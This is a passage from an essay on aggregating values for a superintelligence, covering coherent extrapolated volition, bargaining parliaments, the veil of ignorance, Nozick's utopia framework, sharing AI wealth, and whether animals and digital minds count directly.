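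These are good reasons to expect agreement on a decent minimum. They are weaker reasons to expect agreement about distant galaxies, which nobody needs for a decent life. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better with absolute power than a machine that makes paperclips would. He presents the view that everyone is a menace to everyone else as the conclusion the argument reaches if left unchecked. He concludes that we live together peacefully partly because none of us has to find out what the others would do as dictator.

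Nobody has worked out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, so we don't know how much they would agree on. If they agreed on preventing extinction, hunger and torture but on little else, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would prevent those harms and leave most other matters undecided. Yudkowsky guessed in 2004 that people would want roughly this. But matters that involve resources won't stay undecided for long, because whoever reaches the resources first will use them.

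### A parliament of delegates

People whose values differ can still make deals. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers people who would each like to spend their share of the future on simulations of themselves, but who also see some value in "consensium", a use of resources that everybody likes. Suppose a thousand of them have one unit of resources each. A unit spent on self-simulation is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to anyone else, and a unit spent on consensium is worth 0.01 to everybody. If they all switch to consensium, each gets 10 instead of 1. But anyone who switches alone gives up 1 to gain 0.01, so each person would rather the others switch, and they need some way to make a binding agreement.

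In a 2009 blog post, Nick Bostrom sketched a method for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Before voting, the delegates must bargain as if the vote were a lottery in which a motion with 30% of the votes had a 30% chance of winning, although the motion with the most votes actually wins. Without this pretence, delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats would never need to bargain. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord worked the idea out in detail in 2021.

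Arbital's entry uses the same parliament for CEV, with delegates who represent people's extrapolated wishes. This would help the reindeer herders who stood to lose their pastures to solar farms. They are only 5% of the population, but their delegates could concede every other issue in exchange for the pastures, and the townspeople would probably accept because they can put solar farms elsewhere. A minority that cares intensely about one thing can therefore protect it without seizing power.

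A minority may want to hurt other people. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. The delegates must bargain as if the vote were a lottery, so they have to treat the fanatics as having a small chance of absolute power.

A reader suggested an example in which four of five people would give everyone cake, worth 1 to each person, and the fifth would spank the others, worth −5 to each of them. If a lottery gives each person an equal chance of deciding, it is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 to each of the four. They would all rather agree to have no cake, which is worth 0, than face the lottery.

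If the group is all of humanity, the fanatics can be a much smaller share of it, as long as the harm is worse. In the table below, a good future is worth 1 to everyone else.

| Share who want to harm the rest | How bad the harm is | What the lottery is worth to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 times as bad as the good is good | 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 |
| 1% | 100 times | 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 |
| 1% | 1,000 times | 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 |
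| One in a million | 10 million times | about 1 − 10 = −9 |

In the second row, the 99% would accept any deal worth more than −0.01 to them, including one that gives the fanatics the whole future and everyone else nothing. In the last two rows, they would accept a future far worse than nothing. Cederborg's fanatics offer that kind of deal, a lesser punishment for certain instead of a small chance of the maximum one. The lesser punishment can be arbitrarily bad, provided that a superintelligence can think of something much worse, which it probably can.

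The usual advice, to refuse to give in to threats so that nobody gains by making them, doesn't help here because the fanatics would do the harm for its own sake. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses a similar flaw in a standard formula for dividing gains. You might concede a lot to an enemy who otherwise had no choice but to hurt you, but it doesn't follow that you should when they have other options. The post explains the mistake but doesn't offer an entirely satisfactory replacement for the formula.

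In Cederborg's case the lottery gives the fanatics their power, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to abandon it. In a 2023 note added to Arbital's entry, he wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV, and that humans at our present level of intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it anyway.

Cederborg points out that replacing the lottery with a vote would let any solid majority do whatever it wanted to everyone else. Alternatively, the AI could act only if everyone agrees. The fanatics could then demand a lot in return for their consent, but they couldn't leave anyone with less than they already have. Even with a fair starting point, there may be many deals that leave everybody better off, and people can hold out for different ones. *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game*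 distinguishes this bargaining problem from the easier one of getting people to stick to a deal they all prefer.

Cederborg's own fix gives each person some control over wishes about them. A wish about Steve would count only if it showed concern for his wellbeing or if he approved of counting it. This would exclude fanatics' hostile wishes, but someone has to decide whom a wish is about. If Steve wants to keep slaves, other people's wish to stop him is about both Steve, who doesn't approve of counting it, and the slaves, who do. An inquisitor might also want to hurt Steve out of real concern for his soul, although correcting the inquisitor's factual mistakes during extrapolation might remove that wish.

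### Choosing without knowing who you will be

CEV is meant to make people fairer by giving them more information, whereas the older idea of a "veil of ignorance" withholds some. If you had to choose a society's rules without knowing which of its members you would be, you couldn't tailor the rules to favour yourself.

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used this device and reached different conclusions. Harsanyi assumed in the 1950s that you would have an equal chance of being anyone, so you should choose the society with the highest average wellbeing. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that you would have no basis for assigning such probabilities and would be choosing for your whole life, so you should make the worst position as good as possible. In the world of a hundred people, Harsanyi's chooser would pick the unequal boom because its average is higher,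 8.3 against 6. Rawls's chooser would pick the shared gain because the boom leaves ten people at 2.

Harsanyi thought Rawls's rule was absurdly cautious. Someone who followed it in daily life would turn down a wonderful job in another city because the plane might crash on the way. Rawls could answer that people can leave a bad job but often can't leave a bad society. An intelligence explosion is more like choosing a society than choosing a job, because its results may be permanent.

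In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested which principles people choose for an AI assistant. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people imagined or played a game in which members of a group harvested trees, some from dense fields and others from sparse ones. They chose whether the assistant would help where it would raise the group's total harvest most or give priority to the worst-off. Only some participants knew which field they would get when they chose.

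Participants who didn't know their position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did. They also mentioned fairness more often in explaining their choice, and neither attitude to risk nor politics adequately accounted for the difference. When they later learned their position and were allowed to choose again, they were more likely than the others to keep their first choice, even if changing it would have benefited them. This is encouraging because a rule for a superintelligence is of little use if people reject it as soon as they learn their position.

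The result doesn't show that Rawls was right. Harsanyi's chooser also favours the poor when trees or money are being shared, because a little extra does more for someone who has little. And participants had only two principles to choose from. In experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in the 1980s, small groups could also choose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Most groups did so, and hardly any chose Rawls's rule.

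The veil handles Cederborg's fanatics better than the parliament does. If you don't know whether you will be a fanatic or a heretic, you have a 99% chance of being a heretic, and you won't agree to hell for heretics unless the fanatics would enjoy it to an unbelievable degree. Harsanyi removed that exception by refusing to count sadism, envy and malice. He added this moral judgement to the veil, much as Cederborg adds a rule to the parliament.

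The veil works best for dividing things that everybody wants. The participants knew they would want wood, whoever they turned out to be. Behind a veil thick enough for an intelligence explosion, you wouldn't know whether you would be a monk who regards uploading as suicide or an engineer eager to try it. You could ask for a society both could tolerate, but you couldn't say which of them is right. You might not even know whether you would exist. In the crowded world, where 900 newcomers join the original hundred, the verdict depends on whether the veil also covers people who may never be born.

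### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People sometimes dismiss all these schemes by citing a 1951 theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It covers voting rules that turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking. Arrow wanted a rule that always gives a consistent ranking, whatever people's own rankings are. If everyone prefers Earth to space, the group should too. The group's choice between Earth and space should also depend only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of moving into computers. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all these demands make one person a dictator, whose ranking always becomes the group's.

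So even a superintelligence can't find such a rule, because none exists. But a scheme can avoid the theorem by giving up one of the demands. CEV, for example, doesn't have to rank everything, since it doesn't decide matters like pizza toppings. People's rankings may also become less varied once they have thought for longer. If everyone came to see the options as points on a line, from less technology to more, and preferred options nearer their own favourite, majority voting would no longer produce cycles. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite would win.

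The theorem also assumes that the rule ignores how strongly people feel. In the LessWrong discussion *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a commenter argued that a theorem of Harsanyi's from 1955 is more relevant. Suppose that each person, and the group as a whole, chooses consistently between gambles, and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. Harsanyi showed that the group must then be adding up its members' preferences, each multiplied by some weight. With two people, the value of an outcome to the group is

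W = a × (value to Ann) + b × (value to Ben)

apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. The theorem doesn't supply a and b. They depend on how one compares the strength of Ann's feelings with the strength of Ben's, and without some such comparison an impossibility much like Arrow's comes back.

An obvious way to compare people's preferences is to put everyone on the same scale, with 0 for the worst outcome they can face and 1 for the best. This can make very different outcomes look almost equal, even though it sounds fair. Suppose Ann values a wonderful future at 1, nothing at 0, a century of torture at −1,000 and the worst thing a superintelligence could devise at −1,000,000. On the common scale, the wonderful future scores 1 and the century of torture scores about 0.999, so an AI using this scale would conclude that Ann hardly minds which of them she gets.

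## Can each group have its own good outcome?

People need to combine their wishes into one decision only if they all have to live with the result. After an intelligence explosion, there might be enough room for monks, uploads and people who farm by hand to follow their own ideals without disturbing one another.

The best-known version of this idea comes from Robert Nozick. In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), he listed dozens of people, including Moses, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He did not believe one could, and proposed that utopia be a framework in which anyone may start a community, invite others to join and leave if they don't like it. Nobody may force their ideal on anyone else.

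The communities may restrict their members' freedom, because the members can leave. A kibbutz may insist that all its members share equally, and a religious village may ban books. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), a summary of the chapter, gives the example of the Amish, who choose to live without electricity although most outsiders think electricity improves their lives.

Nozick thought the framework would be useful even if one society were best for everybody, because someone would still have to find out which one. A filter, which lets people try many communities and abandon the bad ones, takes less knowledge than designing the best society in advance, since people can tell that a village is miserable without being able to describe a perfect one. The filter depends on people being able to change their minds, rather than on predicting what they would want, as coherent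 extrapolated volition does.

### A universe for every person

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) extended the idea to individuals. Each person would get a simulated universe, which an AI would keep adjusting to their wishes. A person could be a king or a slave, undo things they regretted, and visit other people's universes. Two people could share a universe if they accepted a common set of values. Each would give up some of their own preferences, so they would need the option of a "divorce". Yampolskiy assumed that somebody had already solved the problem of finding out what each person values, and aimed only to avoid having to combine those values.

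The main difficulty is whether the other inhabitants of a user's simulated universe have feelings. If they don't, the user is alone, and Weijers's experiments suggest that many people value reality largely for the people in it. Yampolskiy suggests making users forget that they are in a simulation, partly to prevent this kind of loneliness. If the inhabitants do have feelings, a user who wants to be a cruel king will have real victims. Nobody knows whether an AI could create a character who behaves like a lifelong friend but feels nothing.

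Yampolskiy sees an advantage in that an AI's failure would damage only its own universe. But all the universes would run on computers in the real world, and he accepts that something must guard those computers and divide their capacity. So people would still have to agree on what guards the computers and how their capacity is divided.

### What a common protector would have to do

In his 2001 plan, Yudkowsky discussed Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are uploads living in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that hold trillions of minds. He asked why the polises never go to war. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressor can ruin everybody. If defence is easier, the rulers of an evil polis can create and torture trillions of minds, and no outsider can stop them.

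He compared a world with many independent superintelligences to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new superintelligence has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor is 63% with a hundred superintelligences and over 99% with five hundred.

Yudkowsky therefore expected a Friendly AI to become a single protector underlying the whole Solar System, which he called the Sysop. People could do as they liked with their own matter, but a command to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would fail. The Sysop would also stop anyone from creating a mind in order to abuse it, even on a home computer.

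The obvious objection to a single protector is that everything would depend on it. Suppose the protector has a 1% chance of going bad, and so does each of a hundred independent AIs that run equally large communities. If attack is easier than defence, one bad AI could ruin everyone, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of the hundred goes bad, so the protector is far safer. If defence is easier, the hundred AIs would lose one community on average, while the protector would still have a 1% chance of losing them all. Independence then looks better, unless a bad AI fills its community with more victims than the other ninety-nine have inhabitants. Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to settle this in advance. He thought a Friendly AI would choose separate civilisations if relying on a single protector turned out to be too dangerous.

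Distance makes protection harder. Forethought's *A Nightwatchman on Every Probe* considers space settlement under something like Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts. A message from Earth takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so a central government couldn't answer a call for help in time. As the title suggests, the system enforcing these rules could travel with the settlers, but a correction to any mistake in its design would take just as long to reach them.

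Some people would rather have no protector. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports political theorist Chandran Kukathas's view that Nozick's utopia is achievable only outside the state. The evil polis is a strong reason to disagree, because its victims couldn't leave and nobody would rescue them.

### Equal shares and fast copying

Yudkowsky suggested that everyone alive at the time could receive an equal share of the Solar System, which was one six-billionth when he wrote, and either upload or stay on Earth. The shares can't simply stay equal forever, because digital minds can multiply fast. Suppose there are eight billion people and the protector divides everything again whenever a new one appears. If one upload and all her copies each copy themselves once a second, there will be about 8.6 billion of her after 33 seconds, and together they will own more than half the Solar System.

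Yudkowsky proposed fixing the shares at the start and requiring anyone who creates a new mind to give it a minimum living space, perhaps enough computing power to think at full speed and keep forming memories. If her share contained a million of these minimums, the upload could make 999,999 copies and keep one minimum for herself without taking anything from her neighbours. But each copy would have a millionth of what a neighbour had, through no choice of its own, so the rule would prevent destitution but not inherited inequality.

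### Two communities, with and without opinions about each other

Suppose the people of a valley want to farm by hand and die of old age, while the people of a port want to upload their minds. Each community scores possible arrangements from 0 to 10. In the first version of this example, the valley's people care only about life in the valley. In the second, they believe that uploading kills a person and leaves a copy behind, so they also care what happens in the port.

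| Arrangement | Valley, first version | Valley, second version | Port, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each community lives its own way | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Nobody may upload | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Everybody must upload | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Living apart gives both communities everything they want in the first version, but no arrangement does so in the second. Moving the port further away doesn't help, because the valley's people object to the deaths, not to seeing them. The protector could falsely tell them that uploading had stopped, but then they would only believe they had what they wanted, as in the experience machine. The two sides might agree, for example, that nobody in the port uploads before the age of 60 and that the valley gives up some of its land in return. Both could be fairly content with that deal, though neither would score it a 10.

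Nozick would side with the port. He argued that knowing other people live in ways you find offensive may make you very unhappy, but they haven't harmed you or violated your rights. This is reasonable if the valley merely finds uploading distasteful. But if the port created minds to torture them, the valley would again be objecting to something happening far away to somebody else, and this time Yudkowsky's protector would agree with it. The protector must therefore decide who can be a victim before it can decide which objections to ignore. The original dispute is also about more than taste, because if the valley is right about uploading, people in the port are dying.

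### Being able to leave

The framework relies on people leaving communities that treat them badly, so the protector has to enforce a right to leave. Nozick admitted that the details would be messy, since a community may have paid for someone's education on the condition that they use it there, or may want to punish them for a crime. Leaving a place is also much harder than never joining it, because people become attached to it and make friends. If a community changes its character, members who dislike the new rules can lose much of the life they have built by leaving. He suggested that people could protect themselves by joining only under a contract that promises compensation for such changes.

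He also asked what people may take with them when they leave. Equal shares of the Solar System would help, because people with their own property can afford to leave. A commune that pools everything would remove this protection, unless the protector reserved part of each share that no one could sign away.

Children haven't agreed to join the communities they grow up in. Nozick thought they must somehow learn what other lives are possible, but he saw that a strict community might not want them to hear about a sexually free one a hundred miles away, and he left the problem open. The political theorist William Galston argued that people have a real chance to leave only if they know that alternatives exist, can judge them, are free from brainwashing, and have the skills to live elsewhere. In *There Are No Housewives on Star Trek*, McAvoy (2012) drew on these conditions and on evidence from people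 who had left Anabaptist groups, the tradition that includes the Amish, to argue for a middle course between letting such groups school their children as they please and forcing them to comply with the state.

A superintelligence could quickly teach a young person who leaves a closed community any missing skills and find them a home. It would be less able to help a girl who believes she would go to hell for leaving, or who would never see her mother again if she left. Telling every child about the outside world also has a drawback, because it would change any community whose ideal is to know nothing of that world.

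### Consent, and people made to want what they get

Nozick opposed requiring adults to receive information or wait before joining a new community. He even believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, though he noted that other writers disagree. In an ordinary community, people who join in ignorance can often undo the mistake by leaving once they find out what the place is like. But a community with advanced technology could alter new members' brains on the first day so that they never wanted to use their right to leave. The filter would then stop working, because nobody would leave even a terrible community. The protector could require that such changes be reversible at first, and that members return to their old selves and confirm the choice before making it permanent. This is more paternalistic than Nozick wanted, but his filter depends on it.

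Nozick's original thought experiment has a related problem. Each person imagines a world and the people in it, and anyone who would prefer another world can leave and imagine that one instead. A selfish person might imagine people who want nothing more than to be his slaves, and they would never leave. Nozick therefore added a rule that nobody may describe people in a way that he knows will make them want to live in his world most.

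In 1974 this rule only fixed a technical problem in a thought experiment, because, as he said, we can't create all the people we would like to exist. Someone who could build digital minds might be able to. The rule would stop a person from filling an estate with willing servants, but it is hard to say how far it extends, because parents who raise a child in their religion also know that the child will probably prefer it.

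### Rank and the shared world

Some people want things that others can't also have. If a thousand people each want to be the best chess player among them, 999 will be disappointed. Dividing them into a hundred clubs of ten produces a hundred champions, but satisfies only people content to be the best in a small club. Nozick expected lasting communities to contain people who excel at different things and enjoy one another's talents, which would reduce the competition. Yampolskiy makes an explicit exception for anyone who wants other people's wishes to be less well served. Such a person could be crowned before a cheering crowd in a simulated universe, but couldn't defeat real rivals there.

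Other people need the shared world to stay as it is. Yudkowsky thought it might be fair to leave Earth to those who want to remain ordinary humans, if their share of the population is at least as large as Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Earth has about three millionths of that mass, so about 24,000 people out of eight billion would be enough. But mass is an odd measure of Earth's value, since no other planet has rainforests or Jerusalem, and many of those who leave might still care what happens to Earth. The people who stay would also need sunlight, but nearly all the mass in everyone else's shares is in the Sun. A protector could keep sunlight reaching Earth, but it couldn't satisfy both a group that wants an unchanged night sky and a group that wants to take Jupiter apart.

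### Dividing the gains of advanced AI

Existing wealth, rather than the proposed equal shares, could shape the division. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the distribution of wealth before advanced AI turns into permanent property rights in space, and some people buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to treating a permanent underclass as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise wonderful future, even if that underclass is rich by 2026 standards. The descendants of people who sold their galaxies would never have agreed to the sale. Equal shares that people can sell would lead to the same problem more slowly. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts the whole picture, and calls it a failure of imagination to expect owners of OpenAI stock to exchange it for galaxies one day.

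Governments could also prevent a rush to claim space. *How to Make the Future Better* lists options that range from banning ownership of some resources to requiring approval from several countries. The limits could be temporary, or start only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

The proposals politicians are now discussing are about money, and most cover only one country. In June 2026 US senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* gives the threshold as $200 million in annual revenue. Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund's stock would be worth about $7 trillion, and that paying out 5% a year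 would give everyone in America more than $1,000. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's shareholder votes to block company decisions that hurt the public.

The companies' own ideas are milder. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) mentions reports from July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company and suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and the wider economy, though it calls its ideas early and exploratory. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

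Public ownership could make the public less willing to restrain AI. The New Republic warns that under the Sanders bill Americans would depend on the success of companies that displace their jobs and burn fossil fuel. The sums are also modest so far. The $7 trillion comes to roughly $20,000 per American, whereas Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 per Norwegian, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*.

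Sanders justifies his bill by saying that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, but most people live outside the United States. If the same 5% payout went to everyone on Earth, each person would get about $43 a year. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that the country where an AI company is based has no sole claim to its profits, because their value may also depend on workers, users, data and natural resources in many other countries. It lists royalties, taxes collected where the income arises, treaties and internationally governed funds as possible remedies, without choosing among them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's paper, though mostly about the United States, also says that solutions must ultimately be global. But OpenAI's proposed fund is for citizens, so a herder in Mongolia would receive nothing from it or from the Sanders bill, even if an intelligence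 explosion greatly changed the herder's pastures.

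## Do animals and digital minds count directly, or only through humans who care about them?

All these plans for sharing the gains give shares to people. A herder in Mongolia may one day receive something from an international fund, but the herder's goats will benefit only if somebody decides to spend money on them. Digital minds, such as uploads or AIs that can feel, are in the same position unless they have shares of their own.

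Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would care about animals exactly as much as humans would want it to after learning more and thinking longer. Animals would therefore count indirectly, through the people who care about them. The direct view is that the AI should consider animals' own interests, whatever people think.

### Relying on people who care

In Arbital's entry on CEV, Yudkowsky argues for leaving out other mammals because we may be wrong about how much they matter, and including their wishes from the start could make the mistake permanent. In his view, if mammals do matter a great deal, almost everyone would come to see this after enough thought, and the AI would act on it. If people wouldn't, he concludes, including the animals wasn't right in the first place.

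That conclusion depends on his theory that "right" means roughly what we would want after such reflection. Someone who believes a pig's pain is bad regardless of what humans conclude has no reason to accept it.

He also worries that animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and that animals could outvote humanity and choose a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other animals that suffer. When he considers including every intelligent species in the universe, he compares the wishes some of them might have to those of an ichneumonid wasp, whose young eat caterpillars alive.

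His remaining reason is fairness between people. Suppose vegans want the AI to protect animals and most other people don't care. A programmer has no special reason to side with the vegans, but can give everyone equal influence and let the vegans use theirs to protect animals. In a parliament of delegates, the vegans could bargain for the animals as the reindeer herders could for their pastures. Yudkowsky expects even a small part of the population to succeed at this, because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence existed.

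Yudkowsky admits that the possibility of error and the danger of strange wishes would equally justify leaving out most humans, since the AI's builders could extrapolate only their own wishes and trust themselves to include everyone else if that turned out to be right. He therefore relies on fairness between people to justify including all humans. CEV includes babies and tribes that have never heard of AI, even though they, like nonhuman mammals, don't pay for the project and won't fight anyone for leaving them out. He replies that ignoring powerless living people would seem much worse than ignoring the dead, and that their relatives might take offence. He adds that these people will live in the future the AI creates, but so will many animals.

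Under this arrangement, the vegans use their influence to protect animals, while everyone else uses theirs to benefit themselves. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid the owners £20 million in compensation and the slaves nothing. The slaves were much better off free, but few people would now call that a fair way to divide the cost.

The minority may also have too little to offer the majority. Arbital's entry describes a future in which 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would like to own artificial people as slaves, and would enjoy it so much that the other 10% couldn't outbid them. Yudkowsky doesn't think the 10% have to give way, since fairness to the owners would be unfair to the slaves. He proposes the repeated extrapolation, which would drop any part of a person that has no concern for others. But an owner who respects every human passes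 this test unless "others" already includes artificial people. The slaves' last protection would be a veto by the project's contributors.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defends a related position in *Human Compatible* (2019). According to Moret, Russell argues that human preferences already include the wellbeing of animals, and that a machine less short-sighted than we are might serve those preferences well enough. He finds it hard to justify building a machine that cares about animals more than humans do. However, Russell wants machines to learn people's preferences mainly from their behavior, and most people buy cheap chicken, which could suggest that they care little about how chickens are treated.

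### Extrapolating everyone who can feel

Moret argues that animals and digital minds should count directly. Under Moret's proposal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a superintelligence would do what all present and future sentient beings would agree they wanted if they had thought for much longer and in better circumstances. The proposal would include any being with more than a negligible chance of being able to feel, because some chance of harming someone is worse than none.

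Moret argues against extrapolating only human wishes by comparing it to a company extrapolating only the wishes of its chief executive, or only those of men. After long reflection, the executive or the men might want the AI to treat everyone else equally. Most people would still reject both schemes, because the executive or the men might not want this, and everyone left out would then have no protection. Animals run the same risk under CEV, since it extrapolates only human wishes.

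This comparison is a good argument against the claim that reflection will correct a bad choice of whom to include, since anyone who believes that should also accept the men-only version. It is a weaker argument for giving animals a say. A men-only scheme wrongs women even if it gives them a perfect world, because it ignores their views about how the world should go. A hen has no such views, so she loses nothing by having no say if the AI looks after her properly.

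Moret also thinks reflective humans are less likely to protect animals than reflective men are to protect women, because people care more about those who resemble them and already treat animals terribly. If men made women suffer all their lives and killed almost all of them before adulthood for a slight benefit to themselves, we would trust the men-only scheme much less than we do now. Factory farming should likewise lower our trust in CEV.

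A defender of CEV can answer that most people know little about factory farms and buy meat out of habit, and that extrapolation would correct for both. Simon Eckerström Liedholm (2026), a biologist at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, cites surveys in which people express concern for farmed and wild animals, although their purchases suggest otherwise. Yudkowsky could see this gap as a weakness that people would overcome, while Moret could see it as a sign that the concern is shallow. The history of farming supports Moret to some extent, but nobody can say how much without knowing how reflection would affect people.

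### Suffering on an enormous scale

If reflective humans did neglect other beings, the harm could be far greater than anything in the chief executive's world. Moret worries about an s-risk, a risk of far more suffering than all that has occurred on Earth so far.

People might spread wildlife to other planets because they love nature, or accidentally seed life there with microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft. They might run detailed simulations of evolution or history in which the animals and people can feel. Some might create suffering minds for entertainment. A superintelligence might also build small subprograms that suffer, because pain guides behaviour, which is why evolution produced it.

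Animals and digital minds are also easier than humans to harm in vast numbers. Copying a program takes far fewer resources than raising a person. Wild animals that suffer keep reproducing without help, whereas humans in their position would rebel, improve their lives or stop having children. And people may not notice that a beetle or a program is suffering, while a human can tell them.

Under Moret's proposal, the AI would count the wishes of suffering minds as soon as those minds existed, so a trillion of them would add a trillion very strong wishes for the suffering to stop. Moret concludes that the AI's own actions would almost never lead to an s-risk. That seems too confident, because the AI can only count minds it recognises as sentient, and the difficulty of recognising them is one of Moret's own reasons for expecting the problem.

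Future minds raise another difficulty, because an AI that had to please whoever existed after it acted could create billions of minds with one trivial wish each, grant those wishes and neglect everybody else. Moret therefore has the AI obey only the beings that exist when it makes a decision. Moret expects these beings to be careful because they would know that any minds they created would later share control. But they could still be tempted to create allies. If 60 beings out of 100 wanted a universe of forests and could get their way, they might approve the creation of 600 more who agreed with them.

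Moret doesn't claim that anyone should try to build this AI. An AI that values digital minds will probably create a lot of them, and if it misjudges what they feel, the result could be worse than if it had ignored them. An error that reversed the AI's goal, so that it gave every sentient being the opposite of what that being wants, would be worse still. The proposal might also provoke such a strong reaction from people who prefer ordinary CEV that animals would end up worse off than if nobody had suggested it.

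### Does a squirrel have wishes to extrapolate?

Moret sees no reason why extrapolation should work for humans but not for animals. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind, without altering anyone's brain, and work out what that mind would want if it learned more and thought longer. Many animals also have simpler minds than ours. Moret admits that we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want, but points out that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either.

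Extrapolating an animal's values still differs greatly in degree from extrapolating a human's. Yudkowsky judges an extrapolation partly by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. You could explain to your friend in one sentence why you brought lemonade instead of orange juice, but nobody could explain to a squirrel why it would favour a particular constitution after a million years of philosophy. The squirrel wants food, warmth and safety from hawks, so if it were upgraded into a mind with opinions about constitutions, most of those opinions would come from whoever designed the upgrade.

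CEV includes newborn babies, who have no opinions about constitutions either, and people whose disabilities will always prevent them from forming political views. Including babies could be defended on the grounds that they will normally grow up to have such opinions, so the extrapolation only continues along a path they are already on. But that defence doesn't cover the second group. Yudkowsky's boundary therefore depends on species rather than on the ability to hold views. This helps avoid quarrels, but the boundary is hard to defend on other grounds.

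A simpler option is to protect animals' welfare without extrapolating their wishes. The AI would follow humanity's extrapolated wishes, but could not cause severe suffering to any being that is probably sentient. This would keep squirrels and other animals from gaining absolute power. It also avoids having to assume, as Moret does, that the wishes of potential prey would outweigh predators' desire to hunt. Lee Wall, a participant in the online *AGI & Animals Symposium* (2026), suggested that a powerful enough AI could read an animal's preferences or welfare directly from its brain, although it would first have to learn which structures to look for.

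However, the programmers would have to write this rule themselves, and Yudkowsky designed CEV so that programmers wouldn't impose their own moral views. They would also have to decide whether the AI must prevent suffering as well as avoid causing it. If it must, it would have to reduce the suffering that hawks cause their prey.

Protecting welfare can also have odd results if the AI adds it all up. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants live on Earth, or 2.5 million for each person. Suppose an ant has a 1% chance of being able to feel and that, if it can, its interests count for a thousandth of a person's. Each person's 2.5 million ants would then count as much as 25 people (2,500,000 × 0.01 × 0.001). Eckerström Liedholm calls this danger the "tyranny of the tiny", and warns that such an AI might accept human extinction as minor damage on the way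 to a better world for copepods, a group of tiny crustaceans. A limit on what the AI may do to any one being avoids this, because it doesn't tell the AI to maximise anything.

### Would an outcome that is good for humans be good for animals?

If animals reliably did well whenever humans did, it would hardly matter whether the AI counted them directly. In March 2026, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, spent a week debating the statement that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well for humans, it will probably go well for animals. Toby Tremlett, who organised the debate, proposed the statement in *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) and defined "probably" as a 70% chance. AGI here means an AI that at least matches humans at virtually all mental tasks.

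Users wrote 18 posts, according to *Best of*, a selection from the week. They also voted by placing themselves on a scale, and the final vote leaned slightly towards disagreement. Steven Rouk, commenting in Tremlett's *AGI & Animals* discussion thread, saw one cluster of people who mostly disagreed and another who slightly agreed, with a large gap where people who mostly agreed would have been. The participants were volunteers with an unusual interest in both AI and animals, so their arguments are more informative than their votes.

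#### Cheap substitutes for meat

Optimists expect technology to end factory farming. An animal wastes feed on growing bones, moving and thinking, so a superintelligence should be able to make meat more cheaply from animal cells. Wall gave a more than 85% chance that factory farms will be gone a century after AGI. Erich Grunewald argued in the discussion thread that meat from animals can't get much cheaper or tastier, while substitutes could still improve a lot.

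*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* disputes the economics, arguing that once technology has cut the cost of equipment, the price of either kind of meat will depend mainly on crops such as corn and soy, so both will be extremely cheap compared with people's incomes. Small animals also waste less feed than large ones. Shrimp need less than two kilograms of feed per kilogram gained, so their price is hard to undercut, and a kilogram of shrimp contains far more animals than a kilogram of beef.

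If price hardly matters, the outcome depends on what people like to eat and what governments allow. The research group Rethink Priorities expects institutions and consumers to become the main obstacles to cultivated meat if AI solves the technical problems. Many participants noted that earlier technology has made people richer but has made farmed animals' lives worse.

Jim Buhler noted that whether ending factory farming counts as a benefit of AI safety work depends on the baseline. It would be an improvement on today. But if AI would kill all humans without that work, farming would end anyway, so ending it can't be credited to that work.

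#### Wild animals and other planets

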